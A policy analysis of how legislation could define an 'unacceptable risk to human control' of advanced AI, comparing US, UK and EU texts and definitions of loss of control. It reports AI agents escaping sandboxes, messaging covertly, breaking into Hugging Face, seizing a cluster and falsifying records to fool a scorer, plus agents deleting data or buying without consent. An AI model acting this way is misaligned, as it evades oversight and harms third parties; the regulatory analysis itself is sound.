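# Defining an "Unacceptable Risk to Human Control" for Advanced AI Systems in Regulation

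## Why regulators need a test for risk to human control

A test for risk to human control is a legal rule that a public authority would use to decide whether the danger of people losing control of an advanced AI system is too great for a company to keep training, running or selling it. Human control means the ability of people with authority over the system to direct it, modify it and shut it down reliably. Loss of control means that this ability has failed, partly or wholly, temporarily or permanently. In 2026, members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament put forward bills that would make some version of this test law. All were still proposals at the start of December 2026, and they differ on almost everything an official would have to establish before acting.

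Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to release it next month. In a few test runs out of thousands, the model worked around an instruction to stop. The company has retrained it and reports that the behaviour has gone. An official with the power to intervene could allow the release, attach conditions or forbid it, and might also order the company to stop using the model in-house. If the official allows a release that ends in loss of control, the mistake could be impossible to correct. But shutting down a system also does damage once hospitals or power companies depend on it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the Department of Homeland Security to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing its rules on shutdown.

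For now, AI companies mostly decide alone whether their systems are safe enough to release. Developers told a House of Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee's list of ten weaknesses in UK safeguards begins with "missing definitions of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds". Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had found in September that UK regulators cannot stop the release of a system they consider too risky, according to its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework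 includes the ability to shut a system down among practical safety measures, but the framework is voluntary, as the National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* notes.

A government without a test can still act, using whatever powers it already has. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new models from Anthropic, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Congress wrote export law to govern who may receive an item, not whether its maker can control it. A company restricted over doubts about its control of a model would want to know what it had to prove to get the restrictions lifted.

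### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislators need something easier to measure than capability, so they usually count the computing used in training. California's SB 53, which is law, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps). According to Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause work on systems above 10^25, a tenth of the Californian figure. The AI Kill Switch Act instead sets its threshold at computing that would cost over $100 million at US cloud prices. All of these thresholds measure the computing that went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A developer who finds a more efficient training method could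 build a more dangerous model below the threshold, which is presumably one reason the AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary of Homeland Security update the definition every year.

An *AI agent* is a system that uses a model to carry out tasks without a person supervising each step. It can run programs, open accounts or send messages. Agents have made control a practical question because they act on other people's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Members of Congress cited that incident in support of new legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

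The *developer* trains the model, and the *operator* runs it or a product built on it. Often one company does both, but a law has to specify who receives an order and at what stage. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover companies that operate a covered system, offer it to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting affiliates. A model that a laboratory keeps for its own use therefore seems to fall outside the Act, although people can lose control of that model too. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this problem in discussing the Hugging Face breach, which involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The UK bill would apply much earlier. The campaign group ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would make it a crime to develop a superintelligent system (roughly, one able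 to overpower the state), with a sentence of up to life imprisonment, even if no one ever uses the system.

*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths and the certainty of ten deaths have the same expected toll, though few people would regulate them identically. With loss of control, the severity could be extreme and the likelihood is disputed, and officials cannot wait for the dispute to be settled. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that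 tests frontier models, believes, but is not certain, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them.

A *trigger* is the condition a legal text sets before an authority may act, a *determination* is the authority's formal finding that the trigger is met, and an *order* is the instruction the authority then gives. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the trigger is a "covered incident", which must already have happened. The Secretary of Homeland Security would make the determination after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could range from suspending particular accounts to shutting the system down, in proportion to the incident, and a company that defied it could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Separating these steps helps in following the debate, because someone can accept the trigger and still think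 that Homeland Security is the wrong department to make the determination, or that a full shutdown is too drastic an order.

### Two existing legal meanings of "unacceptable risk"

The words "unacceptable risk" already have a settled use in EU and US law, and neither use concerns losing control of a model.

The European Commission describes the EU AI Act as a set of risk tiers and calls the top tier, which consists of practices the Act bans, "unacceptable risk". The banned practices include social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, using AI to infer employees' emotions at work. An authority enforcing these bans checks whether a particular use is on the list. It has little open-ended weighing to do because the legislature did most of it when drawing up the list. The list does not include loss of control of a powerful model. The Act deals with the most capable general-purpose models separately,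 under the heading of "systemic risk", where the Commission can call on a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Under US export rules, the Commerce Department can tell an exporter that a shipment needs a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will end up with a foreign military-intelligence user. The rules give no figure for how much risk is unacceptable. Applied to AI, this standard concerns who might obtain a model, regardless of whether the model can be controlled, so a model that nobody could control might raise no concern if nobody suspected diversion. The standard is still a useful precedent because it lets officials act on a forecast without waiting for harm. However, leaving "unacceptable" undefined gives those officials a great deal of discretion.

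No known statute or bill contains the exact phrase "unacceptable risk to human control". The nearest wording is in descriptions of bills and in proposals. A press account of the AI Kill Switch Act, republished by the office of its sponsor, Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), describes the government acting against models that "pose an unacceptable risk to public safety or national security", but the bill itself does not contain the word "unacceptable". The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, once recommended letting a US cabinet secretary keep a system from the public if it presents an "unacceptable risk of harm", which is broader and has no legal force. The phrase is therefore best read as a name for a rule that legislators have not yet written.

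### The main texts and where they stand

Two of the texts in the table are law. The table includes the FRONTIER Act because, unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, it would let an official act on a forecast of catastrophe.

| Text | Date | Legal status | Who decides, or would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, applying in stages | Law | The European Commission, for general-purpose models |
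| SB 53 (California) | Signed September 2025, in effect since January 2026 | Law | Developers assess their own models; the state attorney general can seek penalties for violations |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Bill, in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 2026 | Bill, under revision | Secretary of Commerce |
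| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Introduced 8 September 2026 | Private member's bill; the government does not support it | Secretary of State makes the regulations; criminal courts try offences |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Announced 3 September 2026 | Bills, in committee in November | Congress sets the ban; a new cabinet-level department writes safety rules and reviews models |
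| Anthropic's legislative proposals | Principles published November 2026 | A company's proposal, with no legal force | Independent evaluators would have a role |

The American bills will have to start again if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu wants a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act before then and will join the House Democratic leadership in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, is reworking her bill and may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. Her new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The November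 elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto.

Unlike the other proposals, Anthropic's come from a company that any such law would regulate. In a November essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles that include risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

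The British government has rejected both legislative proposals that parliamentarians have offered it. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back the superintelligence bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The bill had a second reading scheduled for 13 November, but private members' bills rarely become law and this one was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Ministers also rejected an emergency shutdown power that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had proposed adding to a cybersecurity bill. They argued that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model at home would not prevent others from developing or misusing it abroad, LBC reported.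 They did not rule out narrower measures.

This objection has some force, because if a developer trains and runs its models in another country, a British order can do little more than cut off British users. It is weaker against a power over training inside the UK, and it does not settle what the government should count as too dangerous. Burnham has since made that question harder to avoid. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he told a committee of MPs on 30 November that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and he promised to seek an international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A regulator could not apply the principle of human control to a particular model without knowing what retaining control requires and what evidence would show that a company had failed to do so.

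Even a ban on superintelligent AI would need a test, because somebody would have to decide which systems are superintelligent, early enough to stop the work. Supporters of a ban might reply that case-by-case judgement is the wrong approach. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the UK bill, told Parliament that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", Pinsent Masons reported. If he is right, there is no point in examining superintelligent systems one at a time. But the ban's definition of superintelligence would still serve as a test, and a court may end up applying it after the fact.

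Whichever route a legislature takes, it must decide whether an official has to wait for a system to do something, as under the AI Kill Switch Act, or may act on what the system is able to do, as in ControlAI's draft. It must also decide how much risk is too much. The bills give little guidance beyond phrases such as the FRONTIER Act's "imminent catastrophic risk", and the Commons committee thinks the choice belongs to ministers, who answer to Parliament for it. Finally, it must decide how an authority shows that the risk exists and how a company can contest the finding, given that the company holds most of the evidence and the UK's AI Security Institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation.

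## What human control means, and whose control counts

The existing definition of loss of control that is closest to a law in force comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with part of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code treats loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories agree to assess. It describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the "or", losing any one of these abilities is enough, so a company that can still switch its model off but can no longer change how it behaves has lost control in this sense.

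The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment with no legal force, sets a much higher threshold. Its 2025 edition defined loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new wording, arguing that it confines emergency planning to catastrophic cases. That conclusion seems hasty, since a nearly harmless computer worm can also be extremely costly to remove from every machine it has reached. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the older wording and covers both systems that actively undermine control and people who passively give it up.

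These definitions classify some ordinary cases differently. A coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that this fits the literal wording of the Code, since the user could not reliably direct the agent. It does not fit the Safety Report's definition, since people regained control easily. They argue against reading the Code so broadly, because the Code limits systemic risks to those that have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. This reading of the Code is persuasive, but a legislator who copied only the Code's definition into a statute would omit that limit.

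The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, uses an even broader definition. It includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, this definition covers a chatbot that replies in English after a user has asked for French.

### What being in control requires

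All of these definitions rely on the idea of control without defining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and that would not come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, or a fair lottery, because no player can win it reliably.

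Chin and colleagues draw on control theory and cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation in machines and living things, to list four requirements for control. First, people in control must be able to set goals and change them later. Second, they need a working control loop in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do, intervene, and then look again. Third, they need enough capacity to deal with whatever the environment does, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called "requisite variety". A heater that can handle a mild winter but not a blizzard lacks it, as does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Fourth, the goals of the system's parts must fit together, as they do in a delivery company whose drivers also want the parcels to arrive on time.

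This is too broad for a legal definition. It concerns whether people get what they want, and Chin and colleagues accept that people could keep control in this sense without controlling AI systems at all. People could also lose it without any AI gaining it, for instance if fake evidence made with AI overwhelmed the courts. That harm would be serious, but a shutdown power broad enough to cover it would also cover a lot of ordinary software. The list of requirements is more useful to a regulator because it shows where to look for faults. For example, a company with an excellent off switch but no monitoring would not know when to use the switch.

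Safety engineers define control more narrowly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method that safety-critical industries have used for decades. STAMP is a model of how accidents happen, and STPA is the hazard analysis based on it. Under this approach, a system is safe while it stays within set limits, called "safety constraints". If it leaves them, somebody has lost control, even if every component worked as designed.

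In the simplest arrangement, a human controller, such as the staff of an AI company, acts on the system through an actuator, such as a software update or an emergency shutdown. Monitoring serves as the sensor. The staff choose their actions using a process model, which is their understanding of how the AI behaves. An analyst asks how each action could go wrong. The staff might fail to shut the system down when they should, shut it down when they should not, act at the wrong moment, or keep it shut down for the wrong length of time. Timing is especially worrying when the AI works much faster than the people supervising it.

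On this view, loss of control is a hazard, a state that can lead to harm under bad conditions, and a regulator who waits for harm has allowed the hazard to persist. Control also tends to decay before anything visibly fails. Staff grow complacent after a year without incidents, or their understanding of the system goes out of date, and eventually some event exposes the weakness. An authority might therefore find it hard to say when a company lost control. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to only one simple arrangement, and they leave open whether it could be applied to systems more capable than people.

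### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues tried to sort losses of control by severity. They searched 130 works from academics, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios that explained in some causal detail how an AI system could bring about a particular outcome. Forty of those scenarios fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. For 12 of the 40, they could put a dollar figure on the outcome, using existing estimates or their own rough calculations.

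They wanted to rate each scenario on severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They used economic damage as a proxy for both. They took the lower boundary from a 2011 US government risk assessment, in which a cyberattack on data became a national-level event once it cost $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after adjusting for inflation. The upper boundary was existential catastrophe, the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

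| Degree | What it covers | Range | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, possible to contain but perhaps at great cost | From $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

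Stix and colleagues do not count Deviation as loss of control. Each of the 12 scenarios would cost at least about $30 billion, so they conclude that writers on the subject do not use "loss of control" to mean small incidents.

This is a helpful description of the literature, but a legislator should be careful about borrowing the dollar threshold, because it measures damage, and damage and loss of control don't always occur together. The scenarios contained little detail about persistence, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both scales, which puts every case on a single diagonal. A model that copied itself to servers in a dozen countries and then did nothing would be very hard to stop but would so far have caused almost no damage. The graph has no place for such a case, though a regulator would want to know about it that day. The choice of threshold is also debatable,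 since the same 2011 assessment used $100 million for floods and for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure.

The five-level scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* comes closer to measuring control itself. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"*, by the institute's researchers, explains that people can still intervene at level 3, but that this ability may start to break down at level 4. Regulators probably care most about the line between levels 3 and 4, although "may start to break down" is too vague to enforce.

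A bill that uses a term such as "loss-of-control scenario", as the AI Kill Switch Act does, has to specify which degree it means, because the degree determines what an authority can do with the finding. If Deviation is enough, the wiped database qualifies, and officials could spend their time on incidents that a software company can fix in an afternoon. If only Strict loss counts, an authority can apply the test only as a forecast, because no authority would be left after human extinction. An authority could wait for a Bounded loss and still act afterwards, but waiting for that certainty would mean accepting damage of a billion dollars or more. Deviations might still matter as evidence, since Stix and colleagues think some could be early warnings of worse losses of control.

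### Control is not alignment, oversight or security

A system is *aligned* if it behaves as people intend. The Safety Report adds that these people may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Control concerns what people can do when the system does not behave as they intend. A system can be aligned even when its operators cannot correct it. For example, Barrett and colleagues describe an AI that understands its designers' aims better than its operators do, and ignores a command because carrying it out would create a hazard.

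Even if such a system always turned out to be right, people might later want something different and be unable to change its goals to match. They also have no good way of knowing that it is right. A developer can train a model towards one goal, get a model that pursues a slightly different one, and have no test that tells the two apart. Control lets people correct that mistake once they discover it, so it is most valuable when confidence in alignment is misplaced.

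*Human oversight* means that a person watches or approves what a system does. A clerk who clicks "approve" on several hundred steps a day without understanding any of them satisfies a rule that requires human approval, but does not control much, because the clerk doesn't know how the system behaves. Chin and colleagues cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby, which states that a good regulator must have a model of the thing it regulates. Approval can also fail because the system acts without asking for it. OpenAI had trained its Operator agent to ask for consent before buying anything, but according to Stix and colleagues, the agent made a purchase for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

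*Security against misuse* means keeping a model from people who would use it to do harm, or preventing it from helping them. An obedient model can be dangerous if the person instructing it is planning a cyberattack. The Code therefore treats weapons and cyberattacks as systemic risks separate from loss of control. The categories overlap when someone deliberately builds or instructs a system to escape control, which the Safety Report counts as one way control could fail. In that case, a regulator deciding whether control has failed should ask whether anyone with authority can still stop the system, although who instigated the escape matters for punishment.

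### Whose control?

The Code's definition refers to "humans" and the Safety Report's to "anyone". Neither word identifies whose control matters. The proposed UK superintelligence bill refers more specifically to "relevant human authorities".

Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. In their example, a delivery company sets the routes while its drivers steer the trucks. If a driver takes a wrong turn, the company may still get its parcels delivered. AI developers and users have a similar relationship. A developer decides what a model will refuse to do, and a user directs it within those limits. A user who asks for something the developer has ruled out will find the model hard to direct, but the developer has not lost any control.

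The state controls AI mostly by giving orders to companies. This control can fail because a company refuses to carry out an order or because it is unable to. Refusing is ordinary lawbreaking, for which courts and fines already exist. A test for loss of control is needed mainly for when a company would comply but can't.

Humanity as a whole could lose control even if every company kept control of its own systems. Chin and colleagues cite work by Jan Kulveit and others on gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over more of the work that once depended on them. Each company could still switch off its own systems, so an authority would have no obvious company to give an order to. The opposite worry is that a developer has complete control over a very powerful system and no one can restrain the developer. The Code mentions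 concentration of power as a separate risk, and a legislator would do well to treat it separately too, because otherwise the same law would penalise companies for having too much control as well as too little.

### Four hard examples

A thief copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and runs it on rented computers, where it does whatever the thief asks. Under the Safety Report's definition this is not a loss of control, because somebody controls the model. Under the Code the answer depends on whether "humans" includes thieves, although the Code does list vulnerability to theft as a source of systemic risk. Military usage covers theft more clearly. Stix and colleagues found that in defence, "loss of control" can mean that an adversary has seized a weapon. If control belongs to people with authority over the system, they have lost it here. But ordering the developer to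 shut the model down would leave the stolen copy running, so the law would need a different remedy for theft, even if it classed theft as a loss of control.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy can direct it, retrain it and turn it off, but nobody can turn off all the copies. Whether control has been lost therefore depends on whether the law means control of one copy or of all of them. Nuclear regulation provides a precedent for the broader view. Stix and colleagues note that losing track of a radioactive source counts as loss of control there, even if the source has harmed no one. The Singapore Consensus also recognises that people could lose control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. Still, a law that counted every irrevocable release as loss of control would ban open publication of all the models it covered,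 including fairly harmless ones, and a legislature that wants such a ban should enact it openly. It makes more sense to require the assessment before publication, because the model can't be recalled afterwards.

Suppose a manager tells an agent to delete records that a court has ordered the company to keep, and the agent refuses. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal definition, this would be loss of control because the agent acted contrary to its instructions. Under the Code, both refusing and obeying could raise concerns. Refusing reduces the manager's ability to direct the model, but obeying could show "lawlessness", acting without reasonable regard to legal duties, which the Code lists among the tendencies that create systemic risk.

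The solution is to distinguish declining a task from resisting correction. The company keeps control as long as it can still retrain the agent, take it off the job or switch it off. It loses control if the agent locks the manager out of the system to protect the records, even if the agent was right about the law. An exception for shutdown orders that an AI judges unlawful would rely on the AI's judgement just when people had begun to doubt it, though refusing the exception may seem harsh on a well-behaved system. Barrett and colleagues mention a related failure, in which an AI manipulates command authentication so that it treats its rightful controller as an impostor.

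Suppose a regional electricity company uses an agent to balance supply and demand, and has let go of the staff who used to do it. The off switch works, but using it would cause blackouts. Read literally, the Code's definition does not apply, because the company can still shut the agent down. The Safety Report's 2025 wording does not apply either, because the path to regaining control is clear. The 2026 wording might apply, because that path is extremely costly.

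Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it will do in practice, and argue that only the second determines whether anyone is in control. Barrett and colleagues likewise count unwillingness to act because of dependence on the AI as a cause of lost control. They include cases where the dependence is financial or where managers have staked their reputations on the project.

A law should probably not count lost revenue as a loss of control. Almost any company would lose money by switching off a product, so under that definition an operator could lose control simply by building a profitable business. A better test is whether stopping the system would seriously harm other people and whether the operator has a working fallback. By that test, the electricity company has lost control, but it could regain it by rehiring and training staff, without changing the model.

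### What a legal definition has to specify

"Humans" is too vague a term to enforce. The definition should name the operator that runs the system and the developer that can change it, and require them to be able to carry out lawful orders as well as their own decisions. Control by a thief would then not count, and the authority would know whom to address.

The definition also has to specify what humans must be able to control. An agent consists of a model together with its tools and permissions, and the Safety Report treats access and permissions as major influences on how bad a loss of control could become. An operator may be able to restore control over an agent by removing its access to payment systems without changing the model. A definition that refers only to "a model", as the Code's does, does not fit that remedy well. The definition should also state whether copies count, and whose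 copies.

How reliably people must be able to control a system is harder to settle, because none of the definitions attaches a number to "reliably". If a stop command fails once in a thousand attempts, that may be tolerable for one agent, but a company that tries to stop 10,000 agents will leave about ten running. Shutdown therefore needs a stricter standard than everyday direction, where an occasional misunderstood instruction does little damage. A shutdown mechanism also has to work in the worst conditions, including when the system acts to prevent shutdown.

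A sensible limit on how long people can be without control depends on whether they can regain it before the system can do serious or lasting damage, given the access it has. A fixed number of hours would not work, because ten minutes without control of an agent confined to a test computer may be harmless, while an agent with access to cloud servers could use the same ten minutes to copy itself elsewhere.

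*Whether the loss is recoverable* involves two problems, which Stix and colleagues distinguish in their account of persistence. People may be unable to stop the AI from taking further harmful actions, or unable to stop a harmful process it has already started. If an AI helped to release a dangerous virus, switching the AI off would solve the first problem but would not end the epidemic. A definition of loss of control should require only the first problem. The second belongs in the assessment of how much harm would follow, along with the cost of recovery. Otherwise, a company could escape the definition by showing that it could eventually regain control at enormous expense.

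## Criteria based on what a system has done

One way to write a test for loss of control is to list events and let an authority act once one of them has happened. A rule of this kind is a *conduct criterion*, because it looks at what a system has done rather than at what it could do. The AI Kill Switch Act, which is still only a bill, relies on one, since its emergency power depends on a "covered incident" that has already happened. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds:

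- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment, by the system, of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario".

An event does not count if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

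Only the clause on unintended conduct requires that someone was harmed. A single event is enough to meet any of the other clauses, regardless of its consequences.

The shutdown clause does not specify who must interfere with the shutdown. It would cover an agent that disabled its own off switch, but also an employee who blocked a shutdown to protect a product launch, even though the problem there is the employee's conduct and nobody has lost control of the AI. The concealment clause avoids this difficulty because it covers only concealment by the technology itself. However, it would sometimes require officials to establish a system's "intention". They can compare an agent's log with what the agent did, but they would have to infer its intention.

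The Act defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a covered system, outside testing, pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". It gives four examples: the system acts against instructions in a setting that involves critical infrastructure or is otherwise "high-stakes", changes operational rules or safety restrictions without authorisation, subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gains unauthorised access to its own model weights. The Act introduces these examples with the word "including", so any other pursuit of an unintended goal outside testing would also count.

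The phrase "developer or operator" is ambiguous when the two want different things. Suppose an operator builds an agent on another company's model and sets it to copy a rival's customer records, which the model's developer forbids. The better reading is that the goal must be one that neither of them intended. The operator in this example may well be breaking the law, but it has not lost control, because it can stop its agent whenever it likes.

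### What a harm floor gains and loses

California's SB 53, which is law, sets much higher numbers. In the statute's text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and it must arise from a single incident. The model must also have behaved in one of three ways during that incident:

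- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carried out a cyberattack or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

A model that escapes its developer's control therefore poses a catastrophic risk under SB 53 only if the escape could foreseeably contribute to harm on that scale.

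SB 53 mainly requires disclosure and does not use this definition to shut anything down. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and "loss of control" that causes death or injury. The statute does not define loss of control. The fourth kind is a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. It need not cause death or injury, but it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

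A *harm floor* is a minimum such as ten deaths or $1 billion, and its main advantage is certainty. A company knows that an embarrassing fault will not lead to an order, a court can check a death toll, and an official cannot act on a vague suspicion. Harm floors also make bills easier to pass. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes that legislators made to answer the bill's opponents, including one that limited certain incident categories to those that "actually result in harm".

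Numerical thresholds provide less certainty than they seem to. The AI Kill Switch Act does not define "economic damages", so a company and an official could disagree about whether a fall in the victim's share price counts. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 avoids that dispute by excluding lost equity value. Adding up damage also takes time, which is a problem for a power meant for emergencies. In SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, the threshold applies to a forecast, so two careful people can disagree about whether more than 50 deaths were foreseeable.

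The single-incident rule creates another gap. If a model evaded control 200 times and did $10 million of damage each time, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come close to the floor.

A more serious problem is that a harm floor leaves out near misses. How much damage an escaped system does depends partly on what it happens to reach. Two copies of a model might break out in the same way, one into an empty server and the other into a hospital's records. Both escapes reveal the same weakness in the developer's control, but only the second could meet a harm floor. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a real, harmless case in which OpenAI paused a pre-release model after it got out of its isolated test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

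### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of both texts because the agents responsible acted far outside what OpenAI had authorised, but the published accounts mention no deaths or injuries.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May. The company had begun training several research models that it did not plan to release. It meant to keep many of the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they started leaving messages for one another on an internal service for downloading software. On 26 May an agent used the same service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 4 July sustained activity by the agents knocked out the service, and the company opened a security investigation the next day. The leaders handling the investigation did not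 know that the agents had been leaving messages for one another. They fixed the weaknesses they had found, rebuilt the service and let tests of the models' hacking ability resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

The tests gave each agent a hacking problem, and some problems may have been unsolvable. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and those 198 included 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products.

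By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. Over the next two days they spread through its servers, taking login details and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Meanwhile the agents had returned to OpenAI's systems and gained full administrator control of a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. The next day it linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, and on 21 July it disclosed its role. Agents running a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol carried out most of the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol itself also took part.

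OpenAI let three outside researchers examine part of what happened. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of those agents later joined the attack.

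In the investigators' view, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to get the answers to the test. They already had a way to produce correct answers, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got each answer and reject any they had reached by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, and the attack did not improve their scores. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task. According to OpenAI, some refused to take part.

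### The incident under California's law

In August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reported. The law's minimum level of harm explains most of that answer. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the behaviours in the definition of catastrophic risk, but nobody had died and no published account suggests damage close to $1 billion.

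The deception clause is more open to argument. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. That looks like a deceptive technique, even though the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people. The state would still have had to show a materially increased risk of a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It could have argued that 700 agents breaking into a major platform demonstrated such a risk, but that argument depends on a forecast, and the law gives no guidance on how to make one.

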